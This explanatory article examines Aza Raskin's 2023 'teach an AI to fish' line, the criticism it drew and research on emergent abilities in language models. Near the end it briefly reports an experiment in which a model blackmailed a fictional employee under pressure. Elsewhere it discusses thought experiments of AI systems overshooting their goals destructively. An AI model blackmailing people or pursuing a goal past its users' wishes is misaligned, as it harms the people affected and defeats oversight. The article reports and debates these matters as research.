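# Aza Raskin's "Teach an AI to Fish": The 2023 Warning, Its Critics and the Evidence

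## What Raskin said in March 2023

"The AI Dilemma" is a talk about the risks of releasing artificial intelligence (AI) to the public too quickly. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, two founders of the Center for Humane Technology, an American nonprofit, gave it to invited audiences in early 2023. A little over halfway through the recorded version, Raskin adapted the proverb about teaching a man to fish. "Teach an AI to fish, and it'll teach itself biology, chemistry, oceanography, evolutionary theory", he said, adding that it would then "fish all the fish to extinction".

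People who paraphrase the line often drop evolutionary theory. This weakens the line, which depends on the distance between the task and what the AI learns, because evolutionary theory is the subject furthest from anything an angler needs. Transcripts of the recording differ only in small ways. *The AI Dilemma* (Harris and Raskin), a lightly edited version, changes "it'll teach itself" to "will teach itself" but keeps the four subjects and the ending.

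### The speakers and the recording

Raskin trained as a mathematician and dark matter physicist and helped found Mozilla Labs, according to the Center for Humane Technology's profile, *Aza Raskin*. In 2006 he invented infinite scroll, which keeps loading new material as the reader moves down a web page. He regrets the invention, and said in *I regret it*, a Masters of Scale podcast interview, that he had been blind to how others would use it to capture attention. He estimated that it consumes half a million human lifetimes of scrolling every month. He also co-founded the Earth Species Project, which uses AI to try to translate animal communication, so he was a user of the technology as well as a critic when he gave the talk.

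Harris had been a design ethicist at Google, according to the World Economic Forum's profile, *Tristan Harris*. While there, he gave a presentation on how technology companies could protect people from distraction, and the Center grew out of that idea. Misheva's *Center for Human Technology (CHT)* dates the idea to 2013 and the nonprofit to 2018. Both men worked on *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix documentary about the harms of social media, and the talk's title alludes to it.

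According to the Center for Humane Technology's later page on *The AI Dilemma*, insiders from the AI industry brought their worries to the Center, and Harris and Raskin turned them into slides. The Center did not present the talk as its own research. Its notes to the podcast version, *The AI Dilemma* (2023), list showings to heads of institutions and major media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco. The recording was made in San Francisco on 9 March 2023, at what Harris and Raskin described in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) as a private gathering of technologists and decision-makers. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak introduced the speakers. OpenAI released GPT-4 five days later, so every model in the talk predates it. The Center released the audio as a podcast on 24 March and the video on YouTube on 5 April.

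### The proverb

In *Proverb*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2015) traced the saying that Raskin adapted to "Mrs. Dymond", a novel by Thackeray's daughter, Anne Isabella Ritchie. *Macmillan's Magazine* printed the relevant chapter, on almsgiving, in August 1885. In it, a character says that a man who receives a fish "is hungry again in an hour", and that teaching him to catch one does him a good turn. By 1911 another British writer, M. Loane, was calling the saying "oft-quoted", and in Loane's version the pupil is richer all his life. A Canadian newspaper quoted it as a Chinese proverb in 1962, but The Phrase Finder reports no evidence of a Chinese origin. The idea is much older than the saying. A writer in Sapir, a journal of Jewish ideas, notes that people often use the proverb to sum up the highest level of charity described by the medieval philosopher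 Maimonides, which is to set a poor man up with a loan, a partnership or work.

In all these versions, teaching the man to fish is safe because he stops once he has eaten. Raskin kept the proverb's form but replaced the man with an AI, which has no appetite to satisfy and no evident reason to stop.

### Where the line comes in the talk

Harris and Raskin spent about eight minutes on the inner workings of AI models just before the fish line, according to chapter times that a viewer posted under the video. They first described skills, from arithmetic to chemistry, that had appeared in models without anyone planning them. They then turned to models that help improve models, for instance by writing their own training data. Raskin summed up this second part by saying that "nukes don't make stronger nukes", whereas AI makes stronger AI. Harris added that AI is therefore an arms race that strengthens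 every other arms race, since people building weapons of any kind can use it. Raskin then offered the fish line as a "children's parable" and joked that someone would have to update all the children's books.

Raskin could have meant two things by "teach itself." His list of sciences suggests the unplanned skills that came out of ordinary training. His comparison with nuclear weapons, a few seconds earlier, suggests something stronger, a model that uses its own output for its next round of learning. He did not say which he meant, and a listener could easily take away both.

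Raskin moved directly from the parable to the speed of AI progress. "This is like a really hard thing to hold in your head", he said of the growth curves. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by a fixed factor in each period, as in 2, 4, 8, 16, 32. Raskin expected self-generated training data to produce a "double exponential", in which the exponent itself grows exponentially, as in 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536. His evidence that people misjudge such curves was a 2021 forecasting contest with a $30,000 prize pot. Professional forecasters predicted that AI would reach 52% accuracy on competition mathematics in four years, and it passed 50% in less than one. The forecasters missed by a wide margin, but one question from one contest shows only that progress was faster than some well-informed people expected, not that it was exponential or doubly so. In the talk, the parable is therefore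 partly about pace, since the AI learns four sciences and empties the sea before anyone notices a problem.

### How a language model learns

Harris and Raskin were mostly referring to large language models, AI systems that engineers train to predict the next piece of text. Raskin summarized the training for the audience as taking a sentence from the internet, removing some words, and having the model predict the missing words or the ones that come next.

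Engineers first split the training data, an enormous body of text, into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a run of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.69 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower the penalty. It repeats this process an enormous number of times on successive stretches of text.

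The training text contains a great deal of chemistry, and a model will predict the end of a sentence about sodium and chlorine better if its parameters encode something about how the two react. The same is true of every subject that people have written about at length. A language model can be said to teach itself biology in the sense that no person picks out the subject or marks the answers, because the next word of the text serves as the answer. Researchers call this self-supervised learning.

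Still, this is teaching only in a limited sense. Engineers choose the data, write the training program and decide when to stop it. After that, the parameters normally stay the same, however many people use the model. The process has no step in which a model receives a request about fish and decides to study oceanography.

The parable also has the order backwards, because a language model would learn biology and chemistry before anyone taught it to fish. The fishing lesson would come after the main training, when companies usually train a model further for particular purposes. They can use fine-tuning, which means more training on a smaller set of examples for a given task, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of the model's answers steer its behaviour. Harris compared the second method to clicker training for a dog. A defender of the line could reply that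 "fishing" stands for predicting the next word, a narrow task that led to wide knowledge. That reading fits the technology, but it fits the parable's ending less well, because predicting words doesn't use up a supply as fishing does.

Raskin argued that AI's breadth extended beyond text. In 2017 researchers introduced the transformer, a model design that he said takes about 200 lines of code, and the field found that it could treat almost anything as a language. An image becomes a row of patches, a recording becomes a string of tiny sounds, and the model predicts the missing piece in the same way. Once-separate disciplines, each with its own textbooks, merged, so an advance in one became an advance in all. He and Harris named these systems "Gollems", from the initials of "generative large language multi-modal model" and the golem of Jewish folklore, a clay figure that comes to life.

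### What "emergent" means

Harris used the golem to explain emergent capabilities, the main technical idea in this part of the talk. An emergent capability is a skill that is absent in smaller models and appears in larger ones, and that the trend in the smaller models did not predict. To look for one, researchers give the same test to a series of models that differ mainly in size and plot the scores. If the scores stay near the level of guessing for several sizes and then rise sharply, the skill counts as emergent. Raskin described this pattern for arithmetic, saying that the models can't do it, and can't do it, and "at some point, boom". The Center for Humane Technology's YouTube description of *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) lists the paper *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* among the sources.

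Emergence, in the sense of a sudden jump in ability as models grow, differs from two other ideas that Harris and Raskin used beside it. One is that models may gain skills nobody set out to teach. Such a skill is unplanned, but it is not emergent if it improves smoothly and predictably with size. The other is that a skill may go unnoticed in a finished model until somebody tests for it. Raskin called it "the really creepy thing" that researchers had only just found a capability in models that had been out for about two years. A late discovery like this reflects how the models were tested and does not mean that they kept learning in the meantime. The fish line relies only on the mildest of these ideas, that training for one thing brings other skills along with it. Sudden jumps make the line more alarming, but it could be true without them.

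### What the line claims, and what the speakers disclaimed

Raskin's sentence makes three claims: a narrow task leads to broad knowledge, the AI teaches itself without supervision, and it pursues its goal to ruin, past the point at which whoever wanted fish would have wanted it to stop. The third is usually called runaway optimisation. It concerns what a system does, and it does not follow from the first two, which concern what a system knows and how it learned it. A marine biologist can know all four subjects without emptying the sea of fish. The knowledge leads to that outcome only if the system also acts in the world, holds on to one aim and gives no weight to anything else.

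Harris and Raskin had said earlier that they were not describing such a system. About 25 minutes before the parable, Harris told the audience that the talk was not about the "AGI apocalypse" and asked Raskin to explain the phrase. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system as capable as people in every area.) Raskin described an AI that becomes smarter than humans, begins to improve itself and then grants a wish in a way that nobody foresaw. In his example, someone asks to be the richest person alive, and "the AI kills everyone else". He called this a "significant and real concern" but said they were not there to discuss it. When Harris introduced the golems, he said he was not saying that the models "have their own mind and have their own goals". A few minutes after the parable, he described the new AI as "not even optimizing for anything particularly".

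The fish parable is the story Raskin had set aside, in which someone makes a modest request, a very capable system carries it out literally, and the result is a catastrophe. It resembles the philosophers' thought experiment about an AI that turns the world into paperclips, and a listener who remembered only the parable would reasonably conclude that the talk was about runaway machines. Harris encouraged that impression by citing a survey figure on human extinction near the beginning and near the end. Raskin has since moved closer to this story himself. In a later interview, Masters of Scale's *The race no one can win*, he repeated the comparison with nuclear weapons and described a runaway lead in which "you get this explosion of intelligence".

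The contradiction is less serious than it looks, because a person supplies the goal in the parable, and an AI can fish the sea empty without any goals of its own. The talk includes a real example of this, the recommendation systems of social media. As Harris told it, engineers asked those systems to maximise engagement, which seemed innocuous, and the result was addiction, polarisation and false news that nobody had intended. The parable's ending makes sense if the fisher is a recommendation system, but a program that ranks videos does not learn oceanography along the way. The language models of early 2023 had that wide knowledge, but by Harris's own description they were not optimising for anything in particular. Raskin's parable therefore combines the broad learning of language models with the single goal of a recommendation system.

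Most of the harms Harris went on to list, such as scams, blackmail, cyber weapons and automated propaganda, had people behind them anyway. He attributed the danger to a race between companies that none of them could stop alone, and he called for slowing the public release of large language models while research continued. Raskin's fishing example has only one fisher, but overfishing would have suited Harris's argument well, because it is the standard example of a race in which each boat acts sensibly and the fleet destroys the stock.

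## How the claim spread and who objected

Objections to "The AI Dilemma" began with the New York showing, attended by more than a hundred leaders from media, government, philanthropy and business. Steven Levy, a veteran technology journalist, was in the audience and wrote "How to Start an AI Panic" for Wired in March 2023. Levy agreed that companies should be thoughtful about releasing AI, but complained that it is "hard to think clearly if it’s presented as the apocalypse", a line the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt quoted in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*. According to The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023), he also compared the talk to *The Social Dilemma*, which in his view had the tone of *Reefer Madness*, a 1936 film known for its lurid warnings about marijuana.

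Levy was objecting to how the speakers presented the risks. Raskin's fish story, which ends in extinction, is a fair example of what bothered him, but his complaint doesn't depend on that story or settle whether it is true.

### The senator's tweet

Two days after the podcast version came out, Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut with more than a million Twitter followers, wrote that ChatGPT "taught itself to do advanced chemistry". He said that nobody had programmed it to learn the subject, and that it "decided to teach itself" and then shared its knowledge with anyone who asked. He concluded, "Something is coming. We aren't ready."

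Murphy's tweet closely resembles what Harris and Raskin had said about chemistry. The Daily Beast's *This Tweet Is Proof Lawmakers Aren’t Ready for the AI Boom* reported that he got the claim from their presentation, citing one unnamed source close to the situation. That is thin evidence, though the dates and wording fit. He could have heard the podcast or attended the Washington showing. The word "decided" looks like his own addition, since Raskin's line has no such verb.

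Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, replied that Murphy's description was "dangerously misinformed" and that "every sentence is incorrect". She wrote in *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News* that the chatbot contains no agent that could decide anything, and that the system builds a statistical model of its training data, which included plenty of text about chemistry. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, disputed the part about sharing knowledge. She told Gizmodo (2023) that ChatGPT answers the public's chemistry questions because OpenAI gave it an interface for doing so.

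Some of the corrections also went too far. The Daily Beast said ChatGPT cannot teach itself anything because it is a predictive text bot like the one on a phone. That comparison understated ChatGPT's abilities. Gizmodo mentioned in passing that it had passed medical licensing exams.

Murphy responded angrily, accusing his critics of trying to "terminology shame" policymakers and bully them away from regulating new technology. He wrote that he knew AI does not teach itself as a human does and that he was "using shorthand." He stood by his premise that handing so many human functions to AI could be disastrous. Mitchell wished she had been more polite, but she found the charge of bullying strange because she and many of the other critics wanted the same transparency and accountability from technology companies that he did.

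The wording can be defended as shorthand for "taught itself", which loosely describes self-supervised learning, but not for "decided", because nothing in a language model's training corresponds to a decision by the model. Raskin's sentence is only slightly easier to defend than Murphy's, because it still implies that the AI chose to study oceanography after a lesson in fishing.

Murphy's later criticism of AI has focused on the companies. In a June 2025 essay, he accused the leading firms of committing a "fraud" on Americans and racing to deploy "job-killing AGI", according to Perrigo (2025) in *TIME100 AI 2025*.

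Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had advised the Biden White House on AI, made a graver accusation than Mitchell's. He told VentureBeat that the public was facing "an organized campaign of fear-mongering", and he called it disinformation, a word that implies intent. He exempted Murphy, whom he thought "genuinely concerned". He said he did not know who was behind the campaign, but he mentioned a "show-and-tell in D.C. and San Francisco with deep fakes", which sounds like the Harris and Raskin briefings. Harris has described interviewing about a hundred people and then setting out to educate philanthropists, policymakers and the media. That is a campaign in the ordinary sense, but people also campaign for things they believe, and Venkatasubramanian offered no evidence that these speakers were insincere. He had a stronger case that the warnings drew attention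 away from existing harms. He cited automated decision systems that led to audits of Black taxpayers at three times the rate for white taxpayers, a harm that does not depend on whether a chatbot has a mind.

### The training-data objection

Mitchell's remark about training data is the objection to Murphy that applies most directly to the fish line. A language model's knowledge of biology and oceanography comes from what biologists and oceanographers have published, and the phrase "teach itself" leaves out their contribution.

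Whether this also refutes the claim that the skill surprised its makers is a separate question. Weiss-Blatt cited a parallel case in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. Google had said that one of its AI programs learned Bengali, a language it was "never trained to know", but its training turned out to have included Bengali. That refutes Google's claim, which was about what the training included.

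Mitchell's objection explains where the chemistry came from, and it refutes Murphy's statement that chemistry "wasn’t built into the model", at least if that means nobody put it in. But it does not show that anyone expected the skill. Developers may know that their data contain chemistry textbooks and still not know whether the finished model will plan a synthesis correctly or produce confident nonsense. A small model and a large one trained on the same text have different skills, so knowing what is in the text is not enough to predict what a model can do. Judging whether chemistry surprised the developers requires checking the research paper behind the talk's claim.

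However, the developers' surprise shows only that they are poor at predicting what their models can do. That is a good reason to test models before releasing them, but it isn't evidence that the models have started directing their own learning.

### Weiss-Blatt and the charge of moral panic

Weiss-Blatt quoted the fish line in her April 2023 Techdirt article and replied only with "(What?)". Many readers will share that reaction, but it isn't an argument. She also put the line under the heading that the monsters' "final goal may be… extinction". That misreads the line, because the AI's goal is fish and extinction is a side effect. To rebut the parable, a critic would have to show that capable systems do not overshoot the goals people give them, which Weiss-Blatt did not try to do.

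Her charge of anthropomorphism is stronger. *The Social Dilemma* had actors play the algorithms as three men in a control room, and she saw the golems of "The AI Dilemma" as the next step. She warned that treating a program as a person exaggerates what it can do and leads people to fear the wrong things. *GPTs and other gollems* (December 2023) gives a good example from the talk, in which Harris and Raskin gave their golem a first-person goal, to "INCREASE MY CAPABILITIES AND ENTANGLE MYSELF WITH SOCIETY!" This is hard to reconcile with Harris's own statement that the models have no goals. The charge also applies to the fish line, which presents the AI as a pupil that outgrows its teacher.

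A moral panic is public alarm, out of proportion to the threat, in which the media portray a group or thing as a menace to society. Weiss-Blatt argued that the talk repeated the pattern of *The Social Dilemma*, in which a technology with godlike power is blamed for every harm, regardless of what else might have contributed, and the story ends in catastrophe. In *The AI Dilemma's Panic-as-a-Business* (2023), a post on her blog, she added that the talk distracted people from "the real issues". The Techdirt article lists these as deepfakes, bias, cybersecurity and a lack of transparency and accountability. Cybersecurity was also on Harris's list, so Weiss-Blatt and Harris differed more in tone than in subject.

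The phrase "Panic-as-a-Business" is an accusation about motive. Two weeks earlier, Weiss-Blatt had written in Techdirt that panic was a career and source of income for both Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. She listed seven marks of an "AI doomer", including inventing scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity, and said both men had all seven. The charge of inventing such scenarios is unfair to the talk, whose speakers had set that possibility aside. A financial motive also would not make the claims false.

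Mitchell's objection to the survey claim is stronger. Harris had said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from a failure to control AI, but only 162 of the survey's 738 respondents answered that question. By Mitchell's count, 81 people gave a figure of 10% or more, which is half of those who answered but far less than half of the field.

None of this bears on the fish line, which cites no survey.

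### Later criticism

The 2023 Daily Beast critique called Harris a "science populist". The neuroscientist Darshana Narayanan had used that label for gifted storytellers who spin sensational yarns around scientific facts, referring to Yuval Noah Harari, the historian who wrote a New York Times essay on AI with Harris and Raskin. The label fits the fish line rather well, since the line lists four respectable sciences and ends with a sea emptied of fish. The article is also careless in places. It says the talk came a month after the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, but the talk came first. Its main argument is that past campaigns of precaution, such as those against nuclear power and genetically modified crops, did great harm by holding back useful technology. That is a reason to consider the harm slowing AI down could do, even if everything Raskin said were accurate.

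Three years later, Weiss-Blatt was just as critical in *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), her Techdirt review of Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell's documentary *The AI Doc*. She wrote that *The Social Dilemma* and "The AI Dilemma" had both been full of "nonsensical hyperbole". The producers of *The AI Doc* had chosen AI as their subject after watching the "AI Dilemma" talk. She also reported that the Center for Humane Technology had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the pause letter, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people worried about existential risk. *The AI Doc* presents Harris as taking a middle position, so viewers could reasonably have expected to hear about the grant.

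One exchange in the film closely echoes Raskin's line. Roher asks about an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a model blackmailed a fictional employee, and whether it did so without anyone teaching it to. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, an AI safety group, replies that "it learned to do that on its own". Weiss-Blatt objected that Anthropic's researchers had put the model under strong pressure and gone through hundreds of prompts before they got that result. If so, the behaviour was hardly spontaneous, and the film should have made that clear. But pressuring a model is different from training it to blackmail people. Like her objection about training data, this one corrects a misleading impression but doesn't refute the narrower claim that nobody set out to teach the behaviour.

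### Does a language model want fish?

Most of these critics focused on the first half of Raskin's sentence, about learning. *GPTs and other gollems* disputes the second half, arguing that Harris and Raskin applied a social media framework that does not fit. Every like or pause in scrolling helps a recommendation system hold a user's attention, but a language model has no like button. Once trained, it takes a prompt and returns an output, much as a fitted regression line returns a *y* for any *x*, and it does not use yesterday's prompts to answer today's. On this view, it is a tool, like a screwdriver, and any purpose it serves is the user's.

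This is a good objection to the parable as a description of ChatGPT in early 2023. But the claim that the output reflects no predefined objective goes too far, since training always has one. A tool without goals can also do damage once somebody gives it one. Harris and Raskin had made this point seven months earlier in the Center for Humane Technology's *AI Myths and Misconceptions* (2023), a podcast episode that followed up the talk. They listed "just a tool" among five myths about AI. They argued that ordinary tools cannot run in a loop on their own, whereas anyone could now give GPT-4 a goal and have it make and carry out a plan. The fish line depends on a system like this, which can act as well as hold knowledge. None of the five myths concerned the charge that the talk had exaggerated.

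### Admirers and replies

By the time of that episode, in May 2023, more than 1.6 million people had viewed the talk on YouTube. The fish line also had admirers. A blog post from the same month, *What happens when you teach an AI how to fish?*, took its title from the line and ended by quoting it in full beneath the two traditional lines of the proverb. The blogger used it as a flourish and did not defend it as science. The post's factual points were more sober, including that nobody can yet verify what knowledge a language model contains.

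A parable may invent its events, but its lesson has to be sound, and listeners need to be able to tell invention from report. Raskin had announced his story as a parable, so showing that its events were invented does not rebut it. But he told it in the middle of a run of factual claims, minutes after saying in earnest that models had picked up chemistry. If the Daily Beast's source was right, a United States senator heard the same presentation and came away believing that a chatbot had decided to study chemistry.

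Harris has answered the charge of scaremongering, though only in general terms. "I get criticized for being a fearmonger", he said in Emerson Collective's 2023 podcast *Technically Optimistic*. He responded by recalling that in 2013 he had tried to warn friends who worked at Instagram and Facebook about where social media was heading. They did not want to think about it, and he felt that he hadn't pushed hard enough. The host, Raffi Krikorian, had attended the San Francisco talk and found it alarmist, but came to think that Harris may have been "ahead of the curve" because GPT-4 came out so soon afterwards. Harris's being right about social media is a reason to listen to him, but it is not evidence about what language models do. The release of GPT-4 supported his sense of how fast AI was advancing more than any claim about how models learn.

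Later in the interview, Harris came close to defending the parable's ending, though he didn't mention the parable itself. He blamed "narrowly defined goals" for most of the world's problems. He said the fastest way for a machine to cure cancer is to kill all the humans. He also borrowed an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot sent for coffee smashes through a wall and kills the owner's grandmother on the way back. Both examples follow the same reasoning as the fish story, but Harris also applied it to companies and political parties, which chase engagement or votes by ruthless means because they will lose to a rival if they don't.

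## Whether AI models teach themselves

Someone who says that an AI model taught itself chemistry could mean that nobody set out to teach it the subject, that it learned without reading any chemistry, or that it chose to learn. Harris and Raskin gave arithmetic, Persian, theory of mind and chemistry as examples of unplanned skills. They listed their sources under the video, so anyone can check which meaning of "taught itself" the research supports.

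### Arithmetic and Persian

Both examples come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), a survey written mostly at Google. The survey plots scores on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models, against the amount of computing used to train each model. One test involved adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. Raskin's "at some point, boom" is a fair description of that graph, although the jump came at a model size about five times larger for LaMDA than for GPT-3.

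Raskin was less accurate about Persian. He told the audience that engineers trained the models to answer questions only in English, that the ability to answer them in Persian then appeared at a certain size, and that "no one knows why". Nobody had trained these models to answer questions in any language. The researchers put two solved examples in the prompt and let the model continue. Nor was size the whole explanation, since Google's PaLM model did better than guessing on the Persian questions with 62 billion parameters, while GPT-3 did not with 175 billion. Wei and colleagues concluded that the skill required PaLM's training data as well as its scale, and noted that PaLM's data contained more multilingual text than LaMDA's. The Bengali case that Weiss-Blatt raised against Google is much like this one.

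Harris also presented the experts as baffled, quoting Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI work, as saying that there were "few compelling explanations" for emergent abilities. The quotation comes from the same survey, which Dean wrote with fifteen co-authors. Harris left out the partial explanation in the survey's next paragraph, which warns that exact-match scores "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence".

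He and Raskin also chose striking cases. Two of the survey's authors sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand and judged 67 of them emergent. The tasks on which performance improved smoothly with model size included simple arithmetic, question answering in Hindi and a test on the periodic table.

### The scoring dispute

In their 2023 paper *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned the warning about exact-match scores into a general objection. Suppose an addition test has five-digit answers and gives a point only if all five digits are right. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵. The score is about 0.03 when *p* is 0.5, 0.33 when it is 0.8, and 0.77 when it is 0.95. Raising *p* from 0.8 to 0.95 adds more to the score than raising it from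 0.5 to 0.8, though the increase in *p* is half as large. A model with a *p* of 0.3 would answer about one question in 400 correctly, so on a test of a hundred questions it would usually score zero and look as if it could not add at all.

The argument depends on *p* rising steadily as models grow, and there is good reason to think it often does. The training penalty for each token, −log *p*, tends to fall smoothly with model size, roughly as a power law. If a model with *N* parameters has a penalty of (*N*/*c*)^α, where *c* is a positive constant and α is negative, then *p* equals exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α), and the score on an answer of *L* digits is *p* to the power *L*. For long answers, that score stays near zero over a wide range of sizes and then climbs steeply, even though *p* never changes suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that real errors are not independent, but their calculated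 curves looked much like the published ones.

They then had models from the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, and scored each answer by how many tokens would have to change to correct it. Under this score, the jump became a steady improvement, although the answers were the same. When they added more questions, even the smallest models beat chance on the original all-or-nothing score. They also found that two of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred scoring methods accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. These were exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives full marks if the model rates the right option most likely and nothing otherwise. Finally, they produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a suitably harsh score.

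Wei and colleagues had already tested part of this explanation. On six tasks where small models scored no better than guessing, the penalty was still falling, which supports Schaeffer's side. But three tasks that required written answers showed a jump even under scores that gave partial credit, and Wei and colleagues could not predict from the falling penalty where the jump would come. Du and colleagues later replied by comparing models by their average penalty over the main training text instead of by size. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they found that on some tasks models only guess until this penalty drops below a threshold, whether or not the score is smooth.

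There is also the practical reply that people who worry about dangerous skills care about when a model first gets a whole task right, which can still happen abruptly. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a chemical synthesis with one wrong step may produce nothing. Schaeffer's result offers a way to anticipate such a jump, provided that somebody measures the smaller steps.

### Later research on emergence

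The dispute is still open. A textbook treatment from October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*, defines emergent abilities as sudden but notes that others contest the suddenness. Most newer experiments track a single model during training instead of comparing finished models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), for instance, accepts Schaeffer's criticism of test scores but still reports abrupt changes.

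The clearest of these experiments is in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It used Pythia, a set of small language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. There were ten models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and models of the same size differed only in the random numbers they started from. One task was to continue a repeated sequence by predicting a single token, so errors could not compound as they do in a five-digit sum. The probability of the right token stayed very low, then jumped between one saved copy and the next. The jump came at a different time in each model. Some of the smallest models never learned the task, but all ten did at each of the two largest sizes. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

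The researchers also found a cause for the leap, which coincided with the appearance of particular attention patterns. These patterns determine which earlier tokens a model draws on when it predicts the next one. When Baherwani and colleagues copied them into the version saved just before the leap, that version could immediately do most of the task. Harsh scoring cannot explain the result, because they tracked the probability itself. But the result does not refute Schaeffer, because he was writing about jumps between models of different sizes and these jumps happened during training. The models are also tiny by current standards.

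Even a sudden change can be predictable. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers with identical settings and tracked when each acquired induction, the ability to continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. A simpler component that looks back at the previous token always forms first. The time it formed predicted almost perfectly the order in which the 30 models would acquire induction (a rank correlation of 0.977), typically with about 15% of training still to go before the skill appeared. This weakens Raskin's claim that no one can predict when a skill will appear. But Howe knew which skill to look for and which component preceded it, and nobody has a list of skills and their precursors for a large commercial model.

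### Theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what someone else believes or wants. Raskin said that GPT had none in 2018 and had almost reached the level of a nine-year-old by November 2022. He cited a news article about tests by Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) describes the tests, which Kosinski adapted from two standard tasks for children. In one, a character finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model has to say what the character thinks is inside. In the other, somebody moves an object while its owner is out of the room. Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged spontaneously in language models or the classic tasks do not measure it. Raskin mentioned only the first possibility in his talk.

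Within weeks, Ullman (2023) tested altered versions of these stories in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. In one, he made the bag labelled "chocolate" transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn inside. GPT-3.5 still answered that the character expected chocolate. This suggests that the model had learned how such stories usually go, though other explanations are possible. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the wording step by step and concluded that models often failed because they missed the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. A model could make that mistake and still have some grasp of beliefs.

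Kosinski later made his own test harder. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks, so that models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). The November 2022 model, which Raskin had placed near the level of a nine-year-old, solved only 20%. Its score was low partly because each task now had eight scenarios, and a model had to get all of them right. If its errors were independent, a model that got 82% of the scenarios right would solve only about 20% of the tasks. The ages in the talk therefore depended heavily on how Kosinski set and marked the test. His results still show improvement from one model to the next, in a skill that no one had set out to teach.

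### Chemistry

Harris's most alarming example was his claim that the models had "silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry". He told the audience that ChatGPT, which anyone could open, was better at research chemistry than many AIs trained for it and could explain how to make nerve gas from hardware-store supplies.

The source was a preprint by Kevin Jablonka and colleagues, *Is GPT-3 all you need for low-data discovery in chemistry?* The chemists had fine-tuned GPT-3 on chemical data rather than simply asking it about chemistry. An earlier workshop paper, *Is GPT-3 all you need for machine learning for chemistry?* (Jablonka, Schwaller and Smit, 2022), describes the method. They turned a table of measurements into questions and answers, such as whether a given material absorbs carbon dioxide well, and trained GPT-3 on as few as ten of them. They tested it on molecules that were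 not in the training data.

GPT-3's results were impressive, but it was most useful where data were scarce, and none of the tasks involved making nerve gas. One task was to sort light-sensitive molecules into five classes by the wavelength they absorb. With ten training examples, GPT-3 reached an accuracy of 0.82, against 0.75 for a statistical model built for these molecules. With 300 examples, the specialised model was ahead, by 0.91 to 0.88. Another task was to predict the wavelength itself. With 350 examples, GPT-3's average error was about 21 nanometres, and the specialised model's was 14.

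Jablonka contradicted almost every point in Harris's account of ChatGPT. He said in Papageorgiou (2024), *GPT-3 transforms chemical research*, that "GPT-3 has not seen most of the chemical literature" and that ChatGPT's answers to chemical questions were typically limited to what one could find on Wikipedia. A model that learns from question-and-answer pairs written by chemists has not silently taught itself chemistry.

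Harris had some excuse, because the preprint's abstract said that the models could do these tasks "by simply prompting them with chemical questions", which sounds like ordinary use of a chatbot. By October 2023 the chemists had changed this to "by fine-tuning them to answer chemical questions", in a version with a new title, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Predictive Chemistry* (2023). Harris also had reason to be surprised that ten examples were enough to make GPT-3 competitive, since OpenAI had not built it for chemistry. Jablonka and colleagues found that it did better with the chemical names of molecules than with more compact notations, possibly because the names carry more chemical meaning. GPT-3 had apparently learned something from general text that the fine-tuning could build on.

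Much of what Harris said has since become true. Jablonka went on to lead ChemBench, a set of more than 2,700 chemistry questions. His team gave the questions to language models and some of them to human chemists. In results published in *Nature Chemistry* in 2025, the best models outscored the best chemists in the study on average, though they failed some basic tasks and were often overconfident. Models have improved a great deal since, so these scores probably understate what models can do now. Answering exam questions is different from doing laboratory work, but it is no longer an exaggeration to say that general-purpose models know chemistry at an expert level.

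### Mythos and hacking

Raskin offered a better example in June 2026. He told Masters of Scale that Anthropic had not trained its Mythos model to be the best in the world at cyberattacks, and that the model "just gained that ability" as a result of how the company trained it. Anthropic had also said, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, that it had not explicitly trained the model for these skills and that they followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working autonomously.

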